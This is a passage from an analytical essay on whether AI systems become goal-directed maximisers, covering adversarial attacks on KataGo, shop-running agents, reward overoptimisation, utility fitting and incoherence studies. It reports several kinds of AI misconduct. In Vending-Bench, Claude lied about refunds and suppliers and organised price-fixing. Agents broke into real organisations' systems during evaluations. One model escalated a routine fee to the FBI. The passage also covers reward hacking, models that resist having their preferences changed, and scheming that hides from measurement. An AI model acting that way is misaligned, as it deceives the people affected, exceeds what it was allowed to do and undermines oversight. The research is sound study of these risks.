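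A second attacker, trained against the version with the rule, found a weakness that was harder to fix. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search.

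Search helped, but not enough. KataGo's effort is measured in "visits", the number of steps its search takes per move:

| Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already far better than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, a move takes over an hour on expensive home hardware. The last two results come from only 50 games each, so the exact rates are uncertain, but increasing search about 2,400-fold clearly did not solve the problem.

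The attacker loses to human amateurs, though it beats a program that beats professionals. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. These results complicate the claim that adversaries select for ever more capable agents, because optimisation produced an attacker with a narrow skill that works on one family of opponents.

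Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training games, and the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation on the same trick. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo against the attacker, then the attacker against the new KataGo, for nine rounds. The final attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although it had used only about a quarter as much computation as the defender. The third defence was a Go program that used a different kind of neural network, the vision transformer. It lost 78% of games to a ring attack at the same level of search.

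The defences did make attacks harder to mount. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round arms race in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in 4% at 4,096. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that another attacker's win rate against KataGo's December 2023 version fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536.

In *Beyond the Board*, a discussion of these results, the pseudonymous writer Gwern suggested that the new attacks might delay the disaster until it was too far ahead for the network to detect. KataGo's developer explained the ring attacks differently. Rings almost never come up when the program plays against itself, and there are a huge number of kinds. A ring can be large or small, and the group inside it can be alive, dead or undecided. Ten yes-or-no features would give 1,024 kinds of ring. The defender has to learn all of them, because an attacker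 can win with any kind that the defender gets wrong.

The second step of the adversary argument, that examples can't cover every situation, also applies to this optimiser. It was trained only to win, but nothing in that training rewarded it for handling positions its own opponents never produced. People, who have played far fewer games, understand rings after a brief explanation. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender might catch up by training against many more kinds of attack, or by updating while an attacker is still learning. The attackers in these experiments could practise indefinitely against an opponent that never changed, an advantage that a bank's fraudsters may not have.

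### Arms races between programs

Core War, a game from 1984, pits very simple agents against each other. Two or more short programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to make the others crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and modify warriors. They tested each warrior in a simulator and kept the ones that were best at surviving and eliminating their opponents.

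On its first attempt, the model wrote warriors that beat an average of only 1.7% of 294 human-designed opponents. After 1,000 rounds of changes aimed at a single opponent, the evolved warriors collectively beat or tied 96.3% of the human warriors. But each one was a specialist that beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average.

The researchers then evolved each new warrior against the winners of earlier rounds. Over time, the warriors did better against human-written opponents they had never faced. When each new warrior faced up to ten past winners instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77%. Separate runs also moved towards similar behaviour, although the programs' code stayed as different as before. This convergence was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs. The researchers estimated that full convergence would take an exponential number of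 rounds.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the study as a picture of the future. In issue 440 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he expects millions of AI agents to compete in fields such as cybersecurity and the economy, and to improve under the pressure. He may be right about the pressure, but the study gives little reason to expect competition to produce agents that plan. The warriors were short fixed programs with no model of their opponents. The most successful ones mostly split into many copies of a running process, so that an enemy had to stop them all. The language model supplied plausible changes, and the selection by results took place outside both the model and the warriors.

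*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) moved the arms race to simulated robots. Agents on one side wrote programs to disrupt a humanoid robot's mission, and agents on the other wrote programs to protect it. The defender began to reject sudden large tilt readings, so the attacker fed the robot a false tilt that grew gradually and passed the filter. When the defender limited how fast reported progress could change, the attacker stayed just under the limit.

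The attackers mostly won. Of 40 attacks on an undefended robot, 30 disrupted the mission. When those 30 attacks were tested against defences, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 tests. Another 30 tests used attacks that had done no harm without a defence, yet the robot reached its goal in only 14, so some of the defences may have made things worse. Fixed rules fared badly here because the attacker could study them and respond. But the defender was also adapting, so being able to revise a plan isn't enough if the attacker finds new attacks faster.

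### Shops run by language models

Games have a winner, so they favour systems that try to win. Shops are a better test of whether a language model trained to be helpful also does better in ordinary commerce by trying to win.

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, most of whom were Anthropic employees. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes and free products. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and it ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if nearly all the customers were staff, it announced that it would end discounts, but it was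 offering them again within days. The shop started with $1,000 and finished with less than $800.

The model agreed when customers asked politely, so they needed neither a money pump nor a clever strategy. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to do what people asked, and suggested that reinforcement learning could one day reward good business decisions.

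In the second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and added a second AI agent as chief executive, with instructions to focus on profit. Weeks with a loss became rare. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic gave it less credit for the improvement than better tools and procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The developers therefore made the business more profit-seeking largely through procedural rules, without giving the model a new goal.

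The shop was still easy to exploit after these fixes. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal tested a version in their newsroom and persuaded it to give away nearly everything, at a loss of more than $1,000. When its AI chief executive tried to restore order, they produced forged documents from a supposed board of directors. The model had no reliable way to check who was entitled to give it orders, and making it pursue profit more strongly wouldn't have fixed that.

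Andon Labs also runs a simulated version called Vending-Bench. In the first edition, from February 2025, an agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to keep its machine in place. The best model finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one human tested. But even good models sometimes failed. In one run, a model treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

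The second edition lasts for a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or cheat. Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with an average of about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Claude's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance. It promised customers refunds that it never paid, and falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them. In the competitive edition, where several agents run machines in the same place, Claude got its rivals to agree on prices, sent them to expensive suppliers and sold them stock at a markup when they ran short.

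In about a year, the same company's models had gone from giving products away to running a cartel. This does not establish that competition selects for ruthless maximisers, because the two settings were so different. The office shop had real customers who were trying to be funny, while the simulation had an explicit order to maximise money and nobody to hurt, which the model sometimes seemed to detect. The model that made more profit was also better at planning and bargaining, as well as more dishonest. Running it again with a strict ban on lying and price-fixing would help separate these causes by showing how much of the $8,000 remains. If most of it does, developers can get the profit without the misconduct. If most of it disappears, a company that enforces the ban will be at a disadvantage.

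The results show that a language model can pursue profit quite effectively throughout a long task because someone asked it to. Setting the model's goal through text is convenient for a business, but it is also a weakness, because a persuasive customer can give the model a different goal in the same way.

### When a search fools its own evaluator

An optimiser has to rank its options, and outside games it usually does so with an imperfect estimate of their value. The option with the highest score may be the one with the biggest error, so a stronger search can exploit the estimate's errors, roughly as the attacker exploited KataGo's.

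Suppose a system picks the plan with the highest estimated value. The true values of ordinary plans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates add random errors of the same size. One plan in 10,000 is a special case. Its true value is −10, but a flaw in the evaluator gives it a score of 10. The results depend on how many plans the system considers:

| Plans considered | Chance that a flawed plan is among them | Average score of the chosen plan | Its average true value |
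|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8.3 | −5.3 |

The score keeps rising with more search, so a developer who watches only the score will think the system is improving. The true value rises at first, because most errors are small, and then collapses. The collapse happens only if there are also rare, very large errors. With ordinary errors alone, every chosen plan would look about twice as good as it is, but more search would still lead to better plans.

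Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured this effect in language models in 2022. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they let one large reward model play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and then optimised answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they simply generated $n$ answers and kept the best, the true score followed

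$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. (This beta is unrelated to the price of moving away.) If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the true score would peak at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the decline. Automatic checks have since replaced reward models for many tasks, but as reward hacking shows, a check can have flaws as well.

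Search can exploit an evaluator's errors, but it made KataGo safer because KataGo searches using the exact rules of Go. When it looks far enough ahead, it reaches the position where the ring has been captured, which even a poor evaluator can score as bad. A system that searches for the most convincing business plan can't look ahead to the following year's accounts in the same way. More search therefore helps when it adds facts about what will happen, but it becomes dangerous if it only gives the same flawed evaluator more candidates to score.

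### Does sampling from a good model limit the damage?

Some participants in online debates think this problem applies only to a kind of planner nobody should build. They argue that people build on methods that have worked before, rather than considering every possible plan and picking whichever seems best. Someone who knows that their judgement is fallible doesn't hire a con artist to write the most persuasive proposal possible. On this view, an agent with a slightly flawed idea of what it wants has no particular reason to look for the flaws.

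Suppose a program scores how much a picture looks like a face. A search through all possible arrangements of pixels will find meaningless patterns with enormous scores. But if we draw 10,000 pictures from a model trained on real photographs and keep the five with the highest scores, we'll probably get faces, because the model hardly ever produces the meaningless patterns. If it produced one in every trillion samples, the chance of finding one among 10,000 would be about 1 in 100 million.

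For language models, this is a good argument for using a predictor to propose plans and then choosing between them. But the argument depends on developers not training the predictor on the evaluator's scores. If they do, it will produce more of the proposals that the evaluator overrates, like the trick in the earlier programming example, even if the agent doesn't intend to fool its evaluator.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more formal remedy in 2015, called a quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do. It ranks them by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, weighting each action by its probability in the base distribution. With $q$ at 1%, it picks from the top 1% of what a person might do, as ranked by estimated utility. With $q$ at 100%, it is a pure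 imitator, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

The advantage is a guarantee that holds even if nobody knows where the evaluator is wrong. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

In the example with flawed plans, a quantilizer with $q$ at 1% picks a flawed plan 1% of the time, since all the flawed plans are in its top 1%. The average true value of its choice is about 1.8, slightly better than the best result in the table. Unlike the maximiser, it doesn't do worse when it can consider more plans. Generating 100 answers from a language model and keeping the best roughly approximates this quantilizer.

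The guarantee weakens over a long task. A 1% risk of disaster is tolerable once, but over 100 independent decisions it gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Choosing whole plans instead of single steps avoids this, but requires a base distribution that contains good plans. If only one human plan in a million would work, a quantilizer with $q$ at 1% will fail at least 99.99% of the time.

Adversaries cause a further problem because the guarantee assumes that bad actions are rare in the base distribution. A fraudster can write a message that would probably persuade a typical person to pay, which makes the bad action common. Picking from the top 1% then offers no protection if the evaluator also believes the story. The imitator that someone thanks for leaving Paris has the same problem. CICERO coped by checking what would happen on the board, and a shopkeeper can likewise check the bank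 account.

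## Do present language models pursue consistent goals?

Present language models answer questions about their preferences quite consistently, and as agents they can pursue an assigned goal for hours. There is much less evidence that they have their own goals that persist across tasks. When they fail at long tasks, they tend to make different errors on each attempt rather than consistently pursue the same wrong goal. This evidence supports claim (c), that systems choose actions for the outcomes they expect, but only within a task. It gives some support to claim (b), that they are as-if utility maximisers, and very little to claim (d), that their goals cover the whole world without limit. No study has found an explicit maximiser inside a language model, as claim (a) would require.

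### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

One can test claim (b) by asking a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking whether a single utility function fits its answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as getting a coffee mug, getting $5,000, or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. The researchers asked for an answer of "A" or "B" to each question 20 times, swapping the two options in half of them so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't look like a preference.

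A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers therefore treated the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose the two means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5. The bottom of the fraction is 1, and $\Phi(1)$ is about 0.84, so the model should pick $x$ 84% of the time. If both variances were 2, it would pick $x$ only 69% of the time, although the means are the same.

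The researchers fitted the 1,000 means and variances to 8,965 comparisons, about 7% of all possible pairs, and then predicted answers they hadn't used for fitting. The predictions were right 92% of the time for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 50.3% of the time for a program that answered at random. As models became more capable, the fit improved and cycles like the fruit trader's became rarer. In the largest models, cycles appeared in fewer than 1% of the triples the researchers sampled.

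This result isn't empty in the way claim (b) can be, because each outcome had the same bell curve in every comparison and the function had to predict new answers. More capable models also came closer to treating gambles as the theory requires. The researchers inferred the utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, from each model's choices, and in more capable models it was closer to the average utility of the possible outcomes.

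Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes on three of the models to predict an outcome's utility. Probes are simple programs that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. They did little better than chance on the smallest model, but on one with 70 billion parameters they were nearly as accurate as the fitted function. Large models therefore seem to represent something like how good an outcome is. The probes give no evidence of the search procedure that an explicit maximiser would also need.

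Two of the findings fit the theory less well. The researchers took more decisive answers as a sign that preferences were becoming complete, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't express a preferential gap. Someone who couldn't rank the Fabergé egg against the wedding album would also have to pick one. To detect a gap, the researchers would have to add a dollar to the egg and see whether the answers shifted.

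Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after up to 60 months. The more capable models' answers fit a hyperbolic curve more closely, and such a curve also describes people's choices. On a hyperbolic curve, the value of a payment after $t$ months might be divided by $1+0.1t$. An agent with this curve prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 next month, which is worth only $982 to it now. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because these are worth $470 and $455 to it now. If it applied the same curve again a year later, it would prefer the $1,000, so a trader could charge it once to switch to the later payment and again to switch back. More capable models may therefore be more consistent in how they rank outcomes without being consistent over time.

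### Do the answers guide behaviour?

The main criticism of these results is that they concern stated preferences. Economists usually trust what people buy more than what they say they would buy, and a language model gives up nothing by answering. A model could also pass the test without having any goal. Human writing reflects widely shared views about which outcomes are good, and a model that had learned them would rank $5,000 above a mug every time. Mazeika and colleagues found that the models' utilities became more alike as the models grew more capable, and they suspect that shared pretraining data is a cause. This convergence would be expected if the models had learned a common scale from the same text.

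Different ways of asking can also produce different answers. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But when asked directly, models tend to deny ranking people's lives by country. It isn't obvious which answer should count as the model's preference.

To get closer to behaviour, the researchers asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. They then checked how often the models chose the option with the highest fitted utility. More capable models did so more often, and the largest did so more than 60% of the time. That is far above chance with so many paintings to choose from, so the fitted utilities help predict answers to questions beyond the original ones. But the models were only answering hypothetical questions, which is very different from acting.

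The fitted utilities were also easy to change. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to answer as a simulated assembly of citizens would, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. One might expect a model's preferences to be harder to change if they were the fixed goal of the classical theory, but results from a small model are weak evidence about how a more capable one would respond to such training.

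A few results bear on claim (d). Reassuringly, the more capable models tended to give lower utility to outcomes in which an AI holds power by force. They also tended to give lower utility to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had been reversed. This resembles the goal-protection that the classical theory predicts, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

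### What models choose to work on

A better source of revealed preferences is a task in which a model picks its own goal and then has to act on it. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions and then guessed its recipe, which had two or four ingredients. The game showed only whether the guess was right. It gave no reward for learning more recipes, and the players didn't know that a test on all the potions would follow.

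Many people worked through possible recipes in order and, once they knew several, practised them in turn. People chose the right ingredients 40% of the time while learning and 64% of the time in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, instead found a recipe that worked and kept making it. They were right more often than people during the learning phase but did worse in the test.

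Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking. The term seems too strong, because the instructions didn't require the models to learn every recipe, and making a known potion didn't break any rules. Still, the models sought success messages even though nobody had offered them a reward for success. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks might well produce this habit, although the experiment can't separate that cause from others.

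Other choices are harder to explain by any goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, tended to choose the potion listed first. Claude also did poorly at the potion game, but much better when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and kept the same structure. A system with a stable goal of learning or succeeding should pursue it equally in both versions.

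The models also differed from one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people and learned nearly every recipe. Separate runs of the same model tended to be much more alike than different people were, so each model had a recognisable style of choosing goals, which is weak evidence for (b). The study gives no support to (d), because the game could not have revealed a goal beyond it. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment, but its choice of goals stayed largely the same when it reasoned more.

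### Do models fail at random or in a consistent direction?

If a model had a wrong goal and pursued it consistently, its failures should look alike. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

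Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, while 1 means its errors cancel out on average.

The researchers used several versions of this split. The simplest to work by hand scores each of the four options in a multiple-choice question as 1 if the model picks it and 0 if not, and adds up the squared differences from the right answer. It gives these results for four imaginary models:

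| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Right 40% of the time, each wrong answer 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Right 90% of the time, wrong answers equally common | 0.013 | 0.187 | 93% |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The model in the third row is much more accurate than the one in the second but has higher incoherence, because incoherence depends only on the kind of errors a model still makes.

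Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions usually take longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were more incoherent than the others but about as accurate.

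One plausible reason is that small deviations add up over many steps, just as a quantilizer's 1% risk of disaster adds up over many decisions. Averaging several answers reduces the problem. With eight, the variance in the table's second row would fall from 0.72 to 0.09 and the incoherence from 60% to 16%. But an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

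Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were equally or more incoherent, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, small networks learned to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

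In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, this is evidence against (d) as a description of how models fail. It also limits (c), because a system that gets distracted during a long task is no longer choosing its actions to achieve the task's outcome.

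### Does the paper overstate its case?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a post by the LessWrong user RobertM, accepts that errors became more incoherent on longer tasks but rejects most of what the paper concludes from this. One complaint is that the paper stresses the few cases where larger models were more incoherent. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest.

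RobertM's more important objection is to the word "incoherent". If a model had tiny variance and even tinier bias, nearly all of its error would be variance, but that wouldn't make its reasoning confused. He also points out that the small networks in the bowl experiment had no wrong goal and were just bad at the task, so their bias is not evidence of what a capable system with a wrong goal would do.

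In the discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, two of the hot mess paper's authors agreed that parts of the blog post went too far, and they changed the term to "error-incoherence". One of them defended the paper itself, arguing that laboratories work hard to reduce total error but not to change its mix, so the mix in weaker models may be a good guide to the mix in stronger ones. He also thought it would be good news if a model's bad behaviour differed from run to run, because many copies would then be less likely to pursue the same harmful end.

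The authors' reply on scheming is less convincing. RobertM says the paper assumes away models that deceive people to pursue a hidden goal. The authors answer that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about a particular outcome we don't want. That is true of a model that schemes nearly every time. But the last row of the table describes a model that makes the same mistake in one attempt out of ten, and it scores 90% incoherent. A model that behaved well nine times and pursued the same hidden goal the tenth would get a similar score.

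Another difficulty is that the measure compares separate attempts. Suppose an agent has to cut a company's costs. In one run it cancels the insurance, and in another it stops paying suppliers. The errors differ, but within each run the agent may work steadily and competently towards the bad result. The paper acknowledges that it didn't measure this kind of consistency, which is the kind that matters to a company that a single run could harm.

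*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* doubts the explanation for the main finding. For many questions, short chains of reasoning can make only one or two answers seem plausible, while long chains can do so for almost any answer. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of what was happening in the models. This objection is reasonable for multiple-choice tests but weaker for the programming tasks, where the researchers measured which unit tests the code passed and found the same pattern. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the pattern but argues that at least three kinds of failure with different causes produce it, so a single number gives developers little help in fixing them.

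These criticisms weaken the forecast more than the finding about longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues themselves say that the forecast depends on the training objective being right. If developers reward the wrong thing, Hägele and colleagues expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve. In the earlier programming example, a model that uses the trick 95.5% of the time and writes a correct program 4.3% of the time has an incoherence of less than 5%. Reward hacking can therefore produce the consistent failures that they otherwise expect to become less important.

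Incoherence wouldn't make a capable system harmless. One commenter agreed that Google is less coherent now than when it had ten employees, with more departments pursuing conflicting goals, but it is also far more capable.

### Looking for a goal inside an agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, represents its goal while it acts. Questionnaires and error counts do not show this. The model saw a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square, one move at a time.

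Their behavioural tests resemble the one with the rat and the lever. A model that had learned a routine such as "go right, then down" would do worse on a rotated grid. The researchers reflected and rotated the grids and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance. The model also fetched a key to unlock a door that blocked its way, and it reached the goal in all of these trials. But it did worse on harder grids, and the share of its moves that were the best available fell from 97.3% on the smallest to 78.7% on the largest.

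When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. If so, the goal in the instructions competed with associations from pretraining, much as a customer's request could compete with profit in Anthropic's shop.

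The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions put the model and the goal within about two squares of their real positions, but showed the walls only vaguely. They helped distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief. If the model represents the goal one square too far left, a bad move may be a sensible step towards that square. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. Some of that agreement must be luck, because there are only four possible moves.

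Other probes predicted the model's next moves. They got the next move right 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, they were more accurate when they used the model's activity from before the reasoning. They predicted five moves in a row 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The model seems to start with a rough plan and then focus on the next step.

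This is some of the best evidence for (c) because it combines behaviour in altered situations with signs of a plan. But it comes from one model in a toy world, with a goal supplied by the prompt. The researchers could also change the model's moves by altering its internal activity, but only when they altered every layer at once, so they couldn't show that the particular activity their probes had read guided the model.

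### Is there a fact about whether a system has a goal?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The paper criticises a definition that counts a system as more goal-directed the better we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues a goal as well as possible. By that standard, a mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze has the goal of getting cheese, and a mouse that wanders at random doesn't. But if the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, and the definition can't distinguish a mouse that is searching hard from one that doesn't care.

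They also ask how finely we should describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and in an ordinary maze all three goals lead to the same behaviour. If a second mouse sees the first turn away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may be making similar guesses about the second. These calculations soon become too large to carry out.

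Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside a system doesn't settle whether it pursues a goal, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but these programs did no better than chance. They conclude that measuring goal-directedness means measuring how well a particular formal model fits a system, and they would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations.

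The weights experiment is weak evidence against studies like the grid study. Many different sets of weights can do the same job, so goals are particularly hard to find in raw weights. Arghal and colleagues instead read the activity of a single network while it worked. Other researchers have tried to separate goals from ability by measuring what a model can do and then how fully it uses that ability when given a task.

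Rajcic and Søgaard are right about how fine-grained goals are, and this matters most for claim (d). A new situation may rule out one description of a model's goal, such as "it wants reward" or "it only wants its tests to pass", but others will always fit everything seen so far. This matters less for claim (c), because a description can be useful for judging risk whether or not it describes an objective property of the agent. For example, "it is trying to finish the program" is useful if it lets us correctly predict that an agent will look for another way when its first attempt fails.

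### Long tasks and wanting

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks can test them, so the method can no longer rank the strongest models.

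A model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily be trusted with two days' work. If its chance of going wrong were the same in every hour, it would complete 80% of five-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes. The rise in horizons is also compatible with the results on incoherence, because horizons measure how often a model fails, while Hägele and colleagues measured whether its failures resemble one another. Models can fail less often on tasks of a given length while their remaining failures are still mostly random.

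Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that systems that succeed at long tasks also tend to want things. His essay opened the LessWrong discussion *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. By "wanting" he means only that a system keeps steering towards some result when obstacles come up. Long real-world tasks are full of unforeseen obstacles, so a system that reliably completes them must want the result in this sense.

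Put this way, the claim is almost a restatement of (c), and the growth in time horizons supports it. That support is imperfect, because a task can be long without involving many surprises. Translating a thousand pages takes a person months, but a system could do it one page at a time without changing its plan. METR's tasks also tend to have clear goals and automatic checks, so success on them is a poor guide to how a model would handle a job whose aims change halfway through.

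The claim also doesn't specify how long the wanting lasts. A builder may deal with late deliveries and a burst pipe to finish a kitchen, then lose interest in it once the client has paid. Soares's argument gives good reason to expect AI agents to persist in this way within a job. Establishing (d) would also require evidence that an agent carries the same goal into its next job, but the studies of present models mostly find goals that depend on the prompt, the wording or even the order of a list.

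Anthropic (July 2026) and OpenAI (August 2026) reported that some of their agents had acted outside their assigned scope during cybersecurity evaluations and broken into the systems of real organisations. METR (August 2026) investigated the OpenAI case and judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation would score them. Even a goal limited to a single task can therefore lead an agent to act far outside that task.

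## Which designs will developers and users choose?

Most buyers want AI systems that finish work on their own but stay within limits, so developers will probably keep building goal-directed agents from language models and adding restrictions to them. At today's level of ability, the restrictions make the agents only slightly less useful. They will limit usefulness more, and become harder to check, as agents find useful plans that people can't understand.

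### The case for agents over advisers

More than a decade ago, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building very capable AI as a tool rather than an agent. A tool works out which action would score best and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with routes. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action.

Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose, partly because people are slow. Suppose a ten-hour job takes nine hours of AI work and one hour of human checking. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the job takes about 65 minutes. Further improvements to the AI can save only about five minutes, while dropping the check saves an hour. In high-frequency trading, where speed is critical, if a human accounts for half the delay, a faster program can at most double the overall speed.

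The check also becomes less useful as the AI improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked between moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes such as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because being good at choosing actions helps them learn. Suppose researchers have 1,000 patients and ten drugs. A fixed plan gives each drug to 100 patients. An adaptive plan could try each drug on 20 patients, drop the eight that look worst and give the remaining two to 400 more patients each, which roughly halves the error in comparing those two. An AI that chooses what to read, which experiment to run and how long to think has a similar advantage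 over one that takes whatever data it gets.

The essay also offers what it calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always restrict itself to giving answers. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and that acting badly does no more harm than answering badly. Neither assumption is true of a system with access to a company's bank account. The proof also does not cover goals that outlast a task, so it supports claim (c), that successful systems will choose actions for their expected outcomes, but not claim (d), that their goals will be unlimited.

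One critic of the essay accepts that agents are useful but thinks tools and agents will specialise more than they compete. On this view, a very large model trained to predict fixed data supplies most of the intelligence, and a thinner layer turns that model into an agent. This is a fair description of current systems, but customers who buy the combination are still choosing an agent, even if most of its ability comes from the predictive model.

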